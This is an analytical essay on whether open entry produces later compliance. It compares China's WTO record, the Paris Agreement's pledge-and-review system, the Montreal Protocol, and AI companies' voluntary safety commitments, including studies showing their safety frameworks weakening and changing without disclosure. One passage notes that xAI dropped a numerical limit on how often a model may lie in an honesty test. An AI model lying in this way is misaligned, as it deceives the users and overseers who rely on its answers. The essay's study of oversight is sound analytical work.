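The Transitional Review Mechanism was supposed to check China's compliance. More than a dozen WTO committees, followed by the General Council, reviewed China's progress each year for eight years, with a final review in 2011. China had to supply a list of information but held that it had no duty to answer members' questions in writing, and it often answered orally or not at all. The Council could recommend action only by consensus, so China could block any recommendation. No penalty followed a bad review, and the committees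 mostly passed on minutes that recorded both sides' views. Members did learn something about Chinese policy, and some later used it in legal complaints.

The United States gave up a stronger annual check on China when China joined the WTO. Until then, the president had to renew normal tariff rates on Chinese goods every year, and Congress could try to block the renewal. Congress never succeeded, but Beijing had to take the possibility seriously. A law passed in 2000 made those rates permanent once China joined and required the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to report each year on China's compliance, as FreightWaves' *USTR faults China for continued WTO obligation shortfalls* notes.

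### What China delivered

China cut its average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% by 2010, as it had promised. It had already cut it from above 40% in the early 1990s, so most of the reduction happened while it was a candidate. It also opened import and export rights to all companies in July 2004, six months early. These promises were specific and had deadlines, so anyone could use customs data or a published law to check whether China had kept them.

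The lasting disputes involve matters that are harder to specify. Other governments complain that China gives its companies cheap loans, land and materials through state banks and state firms, often with no published subsidy. China promised not to require foreign investors to hand over technology in return for approval. American companies have reported that officials or Chinese partners privately press them to hand it over, and that they fear losing business if they complain. China denies forcing transfers, and in 2019 it passed a law forbidding officials to force them.

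USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) assesses separately whether China has adopted market principles and whether it has followed WTO rules. A few years earlier, USTR called China's compliance poor but attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to its state-led economic system and less to breaches of existing rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. If that is right, much of the problem lies in what the entry terms left out. USTR's 2024 report also judged that the state's role had grown over the previous decade, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra WTO Responses, USTR Says*. China's 2001 commitments did not bind its later leaders to the economic direction that other members had expected.

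China's government gives a different account. In a 2018 white paper, it said it had fully kept its entry commitments, and pointed to its tariff cuts and to more than 2,300 national laws and regulations that it had reviewed or revised. Since 2023 it has also published a yearly report on American compliance. China's Ministry of Commerce, or MOFCOM (2025), accused the United States of trade bullying and of double standards on industrial policy. These accusations do not rebut USTR's complaints, but the United States has broken WTO rules too.

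Scholars' views tend to fall between those of the two governments. In 2018, the trade lawyers James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu reviewed the WTO cases against China and found that China had moved at least some way towards opening its market in nearly every completed case. The legal scholar Mark Wu has argued that WTO rules deal well with familiar forms of protection but are poorly suited to an economy in which the Communist Party, state firms and banks are so closely connected. Both can be right, because China's record is good on promises that a court can interpret, and the dispute is largely about conduct that those promises did not clearly cover.

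### Dispute settlement as enforcement after entry

China's entry commitments were legally binding, and any WTO member could sue over them. In a WTO dispute, the two governments first try to settle. If they fail, a panel of three experts rules on the complaint, and until 2019 either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. If the loser did not change its policy within a reasonable time, the winner could ask permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods enough to match the harm.

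WTO complaints led China to change its policies several times. In 2004 the United States complained that China gave its own makers of computer chips a tax rebate that importers did not get, and China agreed to stop. When it joined, China had accepted limits on export taxes that most older members do not have. After it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, the United States, the EU and Japan brought a case, which they won in 2014. China removed the quotas and taxes the following year.

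The remedy was slow, however, and a member that lost had to change its policy but did not have to compensate others for the harm it had already done. In 2012 a panel ruled that China had unfairly shut foreign companies out of processing card payments, a market it had promised to open by the end of 2006. American Express did not get its licence until 2020, by which time a Chinese company dominated the market. A delay like that would matter more in a safety regime, where a breach could cause irreversible harm.

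A 2011 decision also made it harder to prove a case against subsidies that passed through Chinese state firms. The Appellate Body held that a state-owned supplier counts as a "public body", whose cheap sales can be subsidies, only if it has or exercises government authority. Majority state ownership was not enough. The United States came to cite the ruling as an example of judges exceeding their powers.

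The United States began blocking all new appointments to the Appellate Body in 2017. Three judges must hear each appeal, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained. Panels still issue rulings, but a ruling under appeal has no legal force until the Appellate Body decides. Because the Appellate Body can't decide, a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. In 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, in a case China had brought. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reported that on the day of that appeal the United States also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the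 100th refusal later that year.

In May 2026 the EU told other members that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding decision with a right of appeal (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). Some rulings can still be enforced when the loser does not appeal. For example, the United States did not appeal a ruling on its duties on Spanish olives but did not fully comply with it, and members have since authorised the EU to retaliate (SUFE, *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*). China, the EU and others have also joined an arbitration scheme that replaces the missing appeals among its participants, and in 2025 the EU used it to win a case against China over patent lawsuits.

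The United States has not joined the scheme, so neither it nor China can enforce a ruling against the other if the loser appeals. The United States, a founding member, was able to disable the court because every appointment needs the consent of all members. Critics of China's entry had worried instead that a newcomer would weaken the rules.

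## Has the Paris Agreement's open entry led to deeper emission cuts?

The WTO had both a strict and an easy way to join, so researchers could compare them. The Paris Agreement has only an easy one, and nearly every country has used it. Since governments adopted the agreement in December 2015, changes in their policies and in technology have lowered the warming expected by 2100 by almost 1°C. But nearly all of that improvement came before 2022, and nobody can say with much confidence how much of it the agreement caused.

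### How pledge and review works

The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Any state that belongs to the UN's 1992 climate convention can join by ratifying, and nobody checks its laws or emissions first. Each party then writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Many developing countries add a stricter target that they will meet only if they receive outside money.

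Parties report on their emissions and progress every two years. Every five years they review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", first held in 2023. Each party then submits a new target that should go further than its last. Diplomats call this arrangement pledge and review.

Only some of this is legally binding. A party must submit a target every five years, adopt policies aimed at achieving it, and report, but it has no legal duty to achieve the target. The clause on going further uses "will" where the binding duties use "shall", and most lawyers read it as an expectation. In the last hours of the Paris talks, American officials found a "shall" in a clause on rich countries' targets. That binding duty would probably have needed the US Senate's consent, which the Senate would have refused, so the French hosts changed the word to "should".

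A committee of twelve experts handles compliance, and the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". When a party fails to submit a target or a mandatory report, the committee can talk to the government, help it find money or advice, recommend a plan, and publish a finding that the party did not meet its obligation. It cannot rule that a target is too weak or penalise a party for missing one.

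Paris is an admit-first regime only in a loose sense. The parties share a temperature goal, but the treaty does not assign any of them a share of the emission cuts needed to meet it. A country can pledge what it would have done anyway, do it, and comply in full. AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments similarly set their own risk thresholds.

### Who takes part

Before the United States left for a second time in January 2026, the Paris Agreement had 195 parties, counting the EU. Only Iran, Libya and Yemen had never ratified it. An agreement with so few requirements should attract many members, so a better test of participation is whether they meet those requirements.

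About 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting 2035 targets, Tandon and Keating reported in *UNEP* (2025) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Only 60 parties had set 2035 targets by the end of September, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). By 9 November 2026, 163 had submitted new targets, according to a draft decision from this year's climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

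More than four-fifths of the members eventually did what the treaty required, though they faced no penalty for failing to. The management school would count that as a success, and it is one for participation. But the delay weakened the review, because many pledges were still missing when UN officials added them up in autumn 2025, and the officials had to guess many of those.

### What the new targets promise

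The UN climate secretariat's latest count, published in October 2026, covers plans from 154 countries that produce 71% of global emissions (AFP, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, Muser Press, 2026). If those countries carry out their plans, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below if they also meet the targets that depend on outside money. Holding warming below 2°C would take a 37% cut, and holding it to 1.5°C would take 60%. A year earlier the secretariat had estimated a 10% cut, but that figure still included the United States.

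UNEP's annual report on the same question, also from October, is a little more hopeful. Its summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds that the new targets would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, while staying below 2°C would take a 24% cut. It measures cuts from 2025 instead of 2019, so the two reports' estimates are hard to compare directly. By UNEP's estimate, governments have promised a little over half of what the weaker temperature goal requires. UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it for some decades.

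The table shows two series of projections for warming by 2100. The first comes from Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates governments' climate policies, and the second from UNEP.

| Projection for 2100 | 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, targets for the next decade or so | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, adding binding long-term targets | Few countries had any | 2.1°C |
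| UNEP, pledges carried out in full | 3–3.5°C | 2.6°C |

The policy figure for 2015 is from *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* by NewClimate Institute, which helps run Climate Action Tracker. The latest figures are from the tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). UNEP's starting figure is from Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Its latest figure and its current-policy projection of 2.8°C are from Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

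In the tracker's series, policies have improved a great deal since 2015 and near-term targets hardly at all. Governments were then promising much more than they were doing, and their policies have since nearly caught up with their promises. UNEP's series has the pledges improving by between 0.4 and 0.9°C, so the two series disagree about how far ambition has risen. Both have also changed their methods, so a movement of a tenth of a degree in either means little. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that a third of the 0.3°C improvement UNEP announced in 2025 came from a new method of calculation.

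Climate Action Tracker also found that the warming outlook has stalled for five years, with setbacks in some countries cancelling out progress in others. It judged that the 2035 targets, which were supposed to be stronger than earlier ones under the agreement's ratchet, had not meaningfully improved the outlook.

Long-term promises are the exception. Including many governments' pledges to reach net zero emissions around the middle of the century lowers projected warming by half a degree, but most of the leaders who made those pledges will have left office long before then.

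### What has happened to emissions

Global emissions have not fallen. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, which was slightly less than in 2024, but by far less than the uncertainty in the data. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by a combined 7.2 billion.

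The Paris Agreement lets poorer countries' emissions peak later than those of rich countries, so some of the increase in emissions is consistent with what countries promised. That makes it harder to tell who is falling behind, as does the fact that many targets are weak. In a thread on the 2026 report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj wrote that countries on track for their targets typically have targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve, so being on track is poor evidence of effort (Rogelj 2026). Climate Action Tracker works around this by ignoring any target that is weaker than a country's existing policies.

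Membership also does not explain why emissions are rising in some of the largest emitters and falling in others. According to preliminary figures for 2025, emissions rose in China, the United States and Indonesia and fell in India, Russia and the EU, and all six were parties to the agreement that year.

### The agreement or cheaper technology?

For most treaties, researchers can at least try to compare members with outsiders. The Paris Agreement has almost no outsiders, so the evidence is a comparison of before and after, and the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Stiell (2026), the UN's climate chief, wrote in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current pledges. That credits cooperation with a reduction of at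 least 1.4°C. Starting instead from the tracker's 3.6°C under 2015 policies and ending with 2.7°C under today's policies gives a reduction of 0.9°C from all causes combined.

Cheaper technology must account for part of that. Solar panel prices fell by roughly 80% between 2009 and 2015, before the agreement existed, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. They have kept falling, and Stiell himself notes that more than 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would. A government that builds solar farms because they are the cheapest option would do so outside the agreement too.

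But prices also fall because governments add capacity. The price of solar panels has dropped by about a fifth each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled. If the agreement led some countries to install more than they otherwise would have, it made panels cheaper for everyone, including countries that ignored their targets. Some of the credit given to technology may therefore belong to the agreement, but nobody can observe how much.

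NewClimate Institute is confident that the agreement drove national reforms that "would likely not have happened otherwise", though this is an informed judgement rather than an estimate. The most convincing evidence comes from particular cases. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the country's climate law, relying partly on the Paris temperature goal, and within months the government had raised its 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65%. Chayes and Chayes described this mechanism, in which people use an international promise against their own government. It worked in Germany because Germany has independent courts and a constitution that protects the environment.

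The agreement probably contributed to the fall in projected warming, and technology probably contributed more. The stall since 2021 is hard to explain either way, because the agreement stayed in force and clean technology kept getting cheaper. Any percentage split between the two would be guesswork.

### A laboratory test of review

An experiment can run the same agreement with and without its review, which is impossible with the climate record. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did this in *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016). Volunteers played a game for money in small groups, where they could announce what they would contribute to a shared good before deciding what to pay. Only some groups had a review of what members had promised and done.

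The payoffs in such games mirror the basic problem of climate policy. As an invented example, suppose five players hold €10 each, and every euro paid into a common fund returns 40 cents to each of the five. The group gets back €2 for each euro, but the player who paid it gets only 40 cents. If everyone pays in everything, each player ends with €20, but a player who keeps the whole €10 while the other four pay in theirs ends with €26. Each player therefore does best by promising a lot, encouraging the others to pay, and then paying nothing.

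Barrett and Dannenberg found that review raised players' pledges more than their contributions. Players under review wanted to look cooperative, and raising a pledge was cheaper than raising a contribution. The enforcement school would have predicted this, because the review exposed players who fell short but did not penalize them.

An hour-long game leaves out much of what the agreement's supporters rely on, such as courts, voters and falling costs. Its result fits the net zero pledges, which are generous, distant and easy to announce, but it fits the near-term targets poorly. Near-term policies changed more than promises did, at least by Climate Action Tracker's figures, which suggests that something other than the review was driving the policies.

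### Tightening the rules with everyone inside

Parties could in principle fix some of these weaknesses by agreeing on stricter rules for targets. They tried in November 2026 at COP31, that year's UN climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey. They ended the conference on 22 November, two days late, without adopting its main political text, the "Antalya pact".

Accounts of the failure differ. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blamed the EU. According to its report, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses on finance, and the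 EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels.

The conference agreed on 36 other items, including arrangements for a fund that helps countries adapt to climate change, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But Chatterjee and Kung list guidance on what national targets should contain and the programme meant to raise ambition on cutting emissions among the items that failed. Both go automatically onto next year's agenda.

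Because the parties decide by consensus, any large group that dislikes a stricter rule can block it. Downs and colleagues warned about this drawback of broad membership, although a consensus rule would cause trouble in a smaller group too. Some governments have responded by working in coalitions outside the formal talks. Around 80 countries signed a pledge in Antalya to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, and others are drawing up plans to move away from fossil fuels. Governments can join these efforts without waiting for the slowest member, but nothing obliges them to follow through.

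### Leaving and coming back

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | President Obama joins without a Senate vote |
| June 2017 | President Trump announces that the US will leave |
| November 2019 | The US gives formal notice on the first day the treaty allows |
| November 2020 | The withdrawal takes effect, one year later |
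| January 2021 | President Biden signs the papers to rejoin on his first day in office |
| February 2021 | The US is a party again, after the standard 30 days |
| January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal on his first day back |
| January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The treaty imposes only a waiting period on a country that leaves. The United States paid no fine and lost no trade rights. As a donor, it had no funding to lose, and leaving saved it money. When it returned in 2021, the other parties could not demand anything in exchange, though it announced a stronger target two months later.

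Open entry let the United States rejoin the Paris Agreement quickly under Biden. If countries had to comply before joining, the other parties might have spent his whole term negotiating the terms of its return. But a promise that a country can drop and pick up again with each election is of limited use to others deciding how much to invest in cutting their own emissions.

UNEP estimated that the second US withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming. Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing the US targets at 0.06–0.07°C. Both figures measure the effect of losing US pledges. The Trump administration rolled back clean energy policies throughout 2025, while the country was still a party. The agreement gives other members no way to stop or penalize this, so a country that wants to ignore its target has little need to withdraw.

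Penalties alone would not have solved this. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that preceded Paris, a rich country that missed its binding target had to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%. Canada was going to miss its target by a wide margin, and in December 2011 it gave notice that it was withdrawing. Its environment minister said this would save the country about C$14 billion. A regime that punishes members for falling short therefore also has to deter them from leaving, or they will leave to avoid the penalty.

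However, no other country left the Paris Agreement during the United States' first absence, so one large departure did not start a collapse. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice also advised that states have duties to prevent serious climate harm under general international law, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. The opinion is not binding, but it makes leaving a slightly less effective way to escape climate obligations.

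### The Montreal Protocol's delayed obligations

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for admitting countries before they comply and getting them to comply later. It required all members to stop making and using CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but gave developing countries more time. Rich countries had to finish by 1996. Developing countries with low CFC use had to freeze it in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. Newcomers knew their obligations and deadlines when they joined.

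Two other provisions supported the dates. One was the fund that Chayes and Chayes singled out, which has since approved more than $4 billion for projects in developing countries. China and India had stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later began paying in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories over about ten years, with each year's payment depending on verified cuts. The fund could therefore withhold money even though China was already a full member.

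The other provision restricted trade with countries that had not joined. In 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from them, and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out lost access to most of the world's CFC suppliers and buyers. The rule exempted any outsider that could prove it was meeting the limits, so it did not punish countries merely for staying out. Members rarely had to enforce it, because almost every country joined.

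| | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a newcomer owes | A target it sets for itself | Fixed cuts on fixed dates, later for developing countries |
| Money | Climate finance, mostly not tied to meeting targets | A fund that pays the extra costs of compliance |
| Members that fall short | Dialogue and published findings | Help, warnings and, in the last resort, suspension of treaty privileges |
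| Outsiders | No restrictions | No trade in the controlled chemicals |
| Result so far | Global emissions roughly level, at a record high | About 99% of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals phased out |

Developing countries met the 2010 deadline for phasing out CFCs almost completely, apart from small exempted uses such as asthma inhalers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

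The delay let China's production of CFCs grow during the 1990s until it was the largest in the world. Phasing out these chemicals was also much easier than replacing fossil fuels, because a few companies made most of them and the largest, DuPont, had substitutes to sell. The objection from Downs and colleagues, that polluters were ready to make the cuts anyway, is weaker for the developing countries, which had less reason to switch early and switched on the treaty's timetable with the fund's money. The fixed dates, the fund and the trade limits all arrived within a few years of one another, so we cannot tell from the record which mattered most.

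Even the Montreal Protocol needed someone to check on its members after they had complied. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the rise came from eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back. Scientists could detect the gas without China's permission because it drifts across borders. A skipped safety test on an AI model leaves no such trace, so an AI regime that copied Montreal's timetable would have to get its evidence from inside the companies.

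## What have AI companies done after signing voluntary safety commitments?

The first AI safety commitments resembled the Paris Agreement more than the Montreal Protocol. In July 2023 seven American companies signed promises agreed with the White House, and in May 2024 sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Nobody inspected the companies before they signed or had the power to penalise them afterwards. Researchers have since scored both sets of promises, and some companies have revised their safety frameworks often enough for outsiders to see in which direction the promises are changing.

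### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Companies would have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming, and would share information about risks with governments and one another. They would guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model. The companies would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, label audio and images made by AI, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each major new model. The last two commitments were looser. Companies would study AI's risks to society and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

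The companies that signed the White House commitments intended to start at once and continue until regulation covered the same issues. They did not agree on deadlines, a duty to report progress or a body to check it. The commitments are therefore an admit-first regime only in a loose sense, because a company that never fulfilled a promise missed no deadline. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

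The Seoul commitments fit the description better. According to the text published by the UK government, each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. As a last resort, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

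Each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach later, provided that it explained the change and gave its reasons in public.

Companies received publicity on the day they signed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named all sixteen signatories and included statements from most of them. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Inflection never published a safety framework but stayed on the list of signatories.

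### How far companies kept the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 signatories on what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

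Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that area as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but the individual company scores they report match only the lower figure.

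The researchers gave companies no credit for undisclosed work, although they read only the commitment on public reporting as requiring companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security and a good reason not to describe it would therefore have scored zero on security. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because companies have strong reasons to advertise such rewards. The average score for these rewards was 34%, and half the companies scored zero.

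Other marks were easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or images passed the labelling indicators automatically, which helped raise the average for labelling to 92%. The marking was also generous where promises were vague. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents it from detecting abuse there. The 53% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from company documents, with some errors in each direction.

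The study has no baseline, so its scores show how signatories behaved but not how much of that behaviour signing caused. One of its searches went back to the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn marks for things it was already doing.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was the best predictor of a company's score. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

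The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average (69%) than the eight that signed that September (45%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. But this result largely repeats the finding about Forum companies, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum companies and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the later group's average, so the scores show no advantage from early signing by itself.

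The Forum's founders said that members had to build frontier models and show a strong commitment to making them safe. That makes the Forum a mild version of a meet-first club, which requires members to comply before they join. A selection effect could therefore explain its members' high scores. The members are also among the richest companies on the list, and the promises suit them better. For example, a promise to guard the weights of powerful unreleased models means little to a signatory that mostly builds on other companies' models.

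Membership may also have helped. The Forum publishes guidance on writing and applying safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum said its members had shared such information but did not say which companies had shared what, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies. Membership also raised the scores directly, but only slightly, because one of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks.

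### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are a clearer test of compliance because their main promise was to publish a document by a set date. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight.

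| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Companies | How many set capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A framework, first published before it signed | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI | 4 of 4 |
| A framework, first published after it signed | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 5 of 8 |
| Something other than a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | None |
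| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None |

The list of companies with published frameworks seems not to have changed since. Zhu (2026) collected every public version up to September 2026 for *Silent Revision*, a study of how the frameworks change, and found frameworks from the same twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in its 2026 index that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed at Seoul but had not published a framework.

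Sixteen of the twenty signatories had no framework when they signed, and eight of them later published one. Five of those eight frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that would require stronger protection. The other three, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, do not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds in other ways. But by METR's count, Cohere's framework also lacks any condition for halting a model's development or release, and halting was the strongest step the companies had promised to take.

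The companies that published nothing have little in common. Three are Chinese, and Chinese developers are governed more by state regulation than by published company policies. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and the commitments cover only frontier models, so it may have felt it had little to write about. The Technology Innovation Institute is a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, although G42, a company from the same city, did publish.

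Mistral is harder to excuse because it is the leading European developer and still releases new models. When the Future of Life Institute's index gave it a failing grade, the company replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises developers who release their weights openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about some of the grades, but it does not explain Mistral's missing framework, because the Seoul text makes no exception for open models and Meta wrote a framework while releasing its own models' weights.

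None of the eight seems to have faced any consequences. The UK government's page records additions to the list of signatories but no removals. A signatory with no framework has the same standing there as one that has published and revised its framework for years.

### How good are the twelve frameworks?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

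The benchmark is far stricter than anything the companies signed, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promise. It is fairer to compare each company with the best practice of its peers. A company that matched that practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the role of internal auditors.

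Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds tended to rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test, and companies said only that they "may consider" many important steps, including halting development. A reader of such a document could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The shipping rules on tanker discharges had the same weakness until governments required equipment that a port official could see.

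Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that SaferAI, which he founded, had helped to write G42's framework, one of the twelve it scored. The scoring criteria also follow a risk management scheme that SaferAI had proposed. Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check the results. The scores cover only what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

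### Have the commitments grown weaker?

Zhu's study provides the most detailed evidence on whether the signatories have converged since they joined. It analyzes individual commitments, defined as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu matched the commitments in consecutive versions of a framework and recorded whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document.

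Zhu ignored rewording and counted a change as "material" only if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a bad result. Changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counted as weaker.

Seven companies had published at least two versions of their framework. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework. Leaving out the mixed cases lowers the figure to 70%. The table adds up the results for each company.

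| Company | Pairs traced | Commitments in the earlier versions | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 142 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 72 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | 4 | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

The 75% figure excludes the last column, which counts the 173 commitments that companies added, a third of them in one Meta revision. If each addition counts as a gain, the revisions produced about 250 gains and 230 losses. This tally is crude, since a new duty to publish a report hardly makes up for a lost promise to stop training a dangerous model. Still, saying that three-quarters of changes weakened the frameworks would overstate the result, because companies mostly loosened their existing promises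 while adding new ones.

Anthropic's figures also need caution. The company has the most losses partly because its framework started out the most detailed and because the study traced its two largest revisions. Five smaller revisions were outside the main sample. Zhu checked one of these separately and found 56 of 61 commitments unchanged.

Some changes were easy to defend. Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least once a year instead of every six months, and said it was aligning the schedule with regulation. Other changes removed the part an outsider could have checked. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020–2024. The later version compares it with "historical rates" and gives no number. xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a standard honesty test.

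In March 2025, seven weeks after publishing its framework, Meta replaced the file with a slightly edited one without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is how the Seoul text defines frontier AI. The replacement no longer covered models that only match them.

### Did the companies say what they had changed?

The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about changes, so Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn what had changed from the company's own account alone, whether that was a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy of the text. When DeepMind dropped the "2x" from one definition, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. The announcement pointed to the right part of the document but did not reveal that one definition had become vaguer. Zhu calls such a change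 partially announced.

If a partially announced change counts as undisclosed, companies failed to identify 64% of their material changes (252 of 392). The figure is 30% if it includes only changes that the company's account does not refer to at all. For about a third of all material changes, the company named the general subject but left readers to find the details.

Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. When it signed at Seoul, it promised to explain such changes and give its reasons, so this looks like a clear breach.

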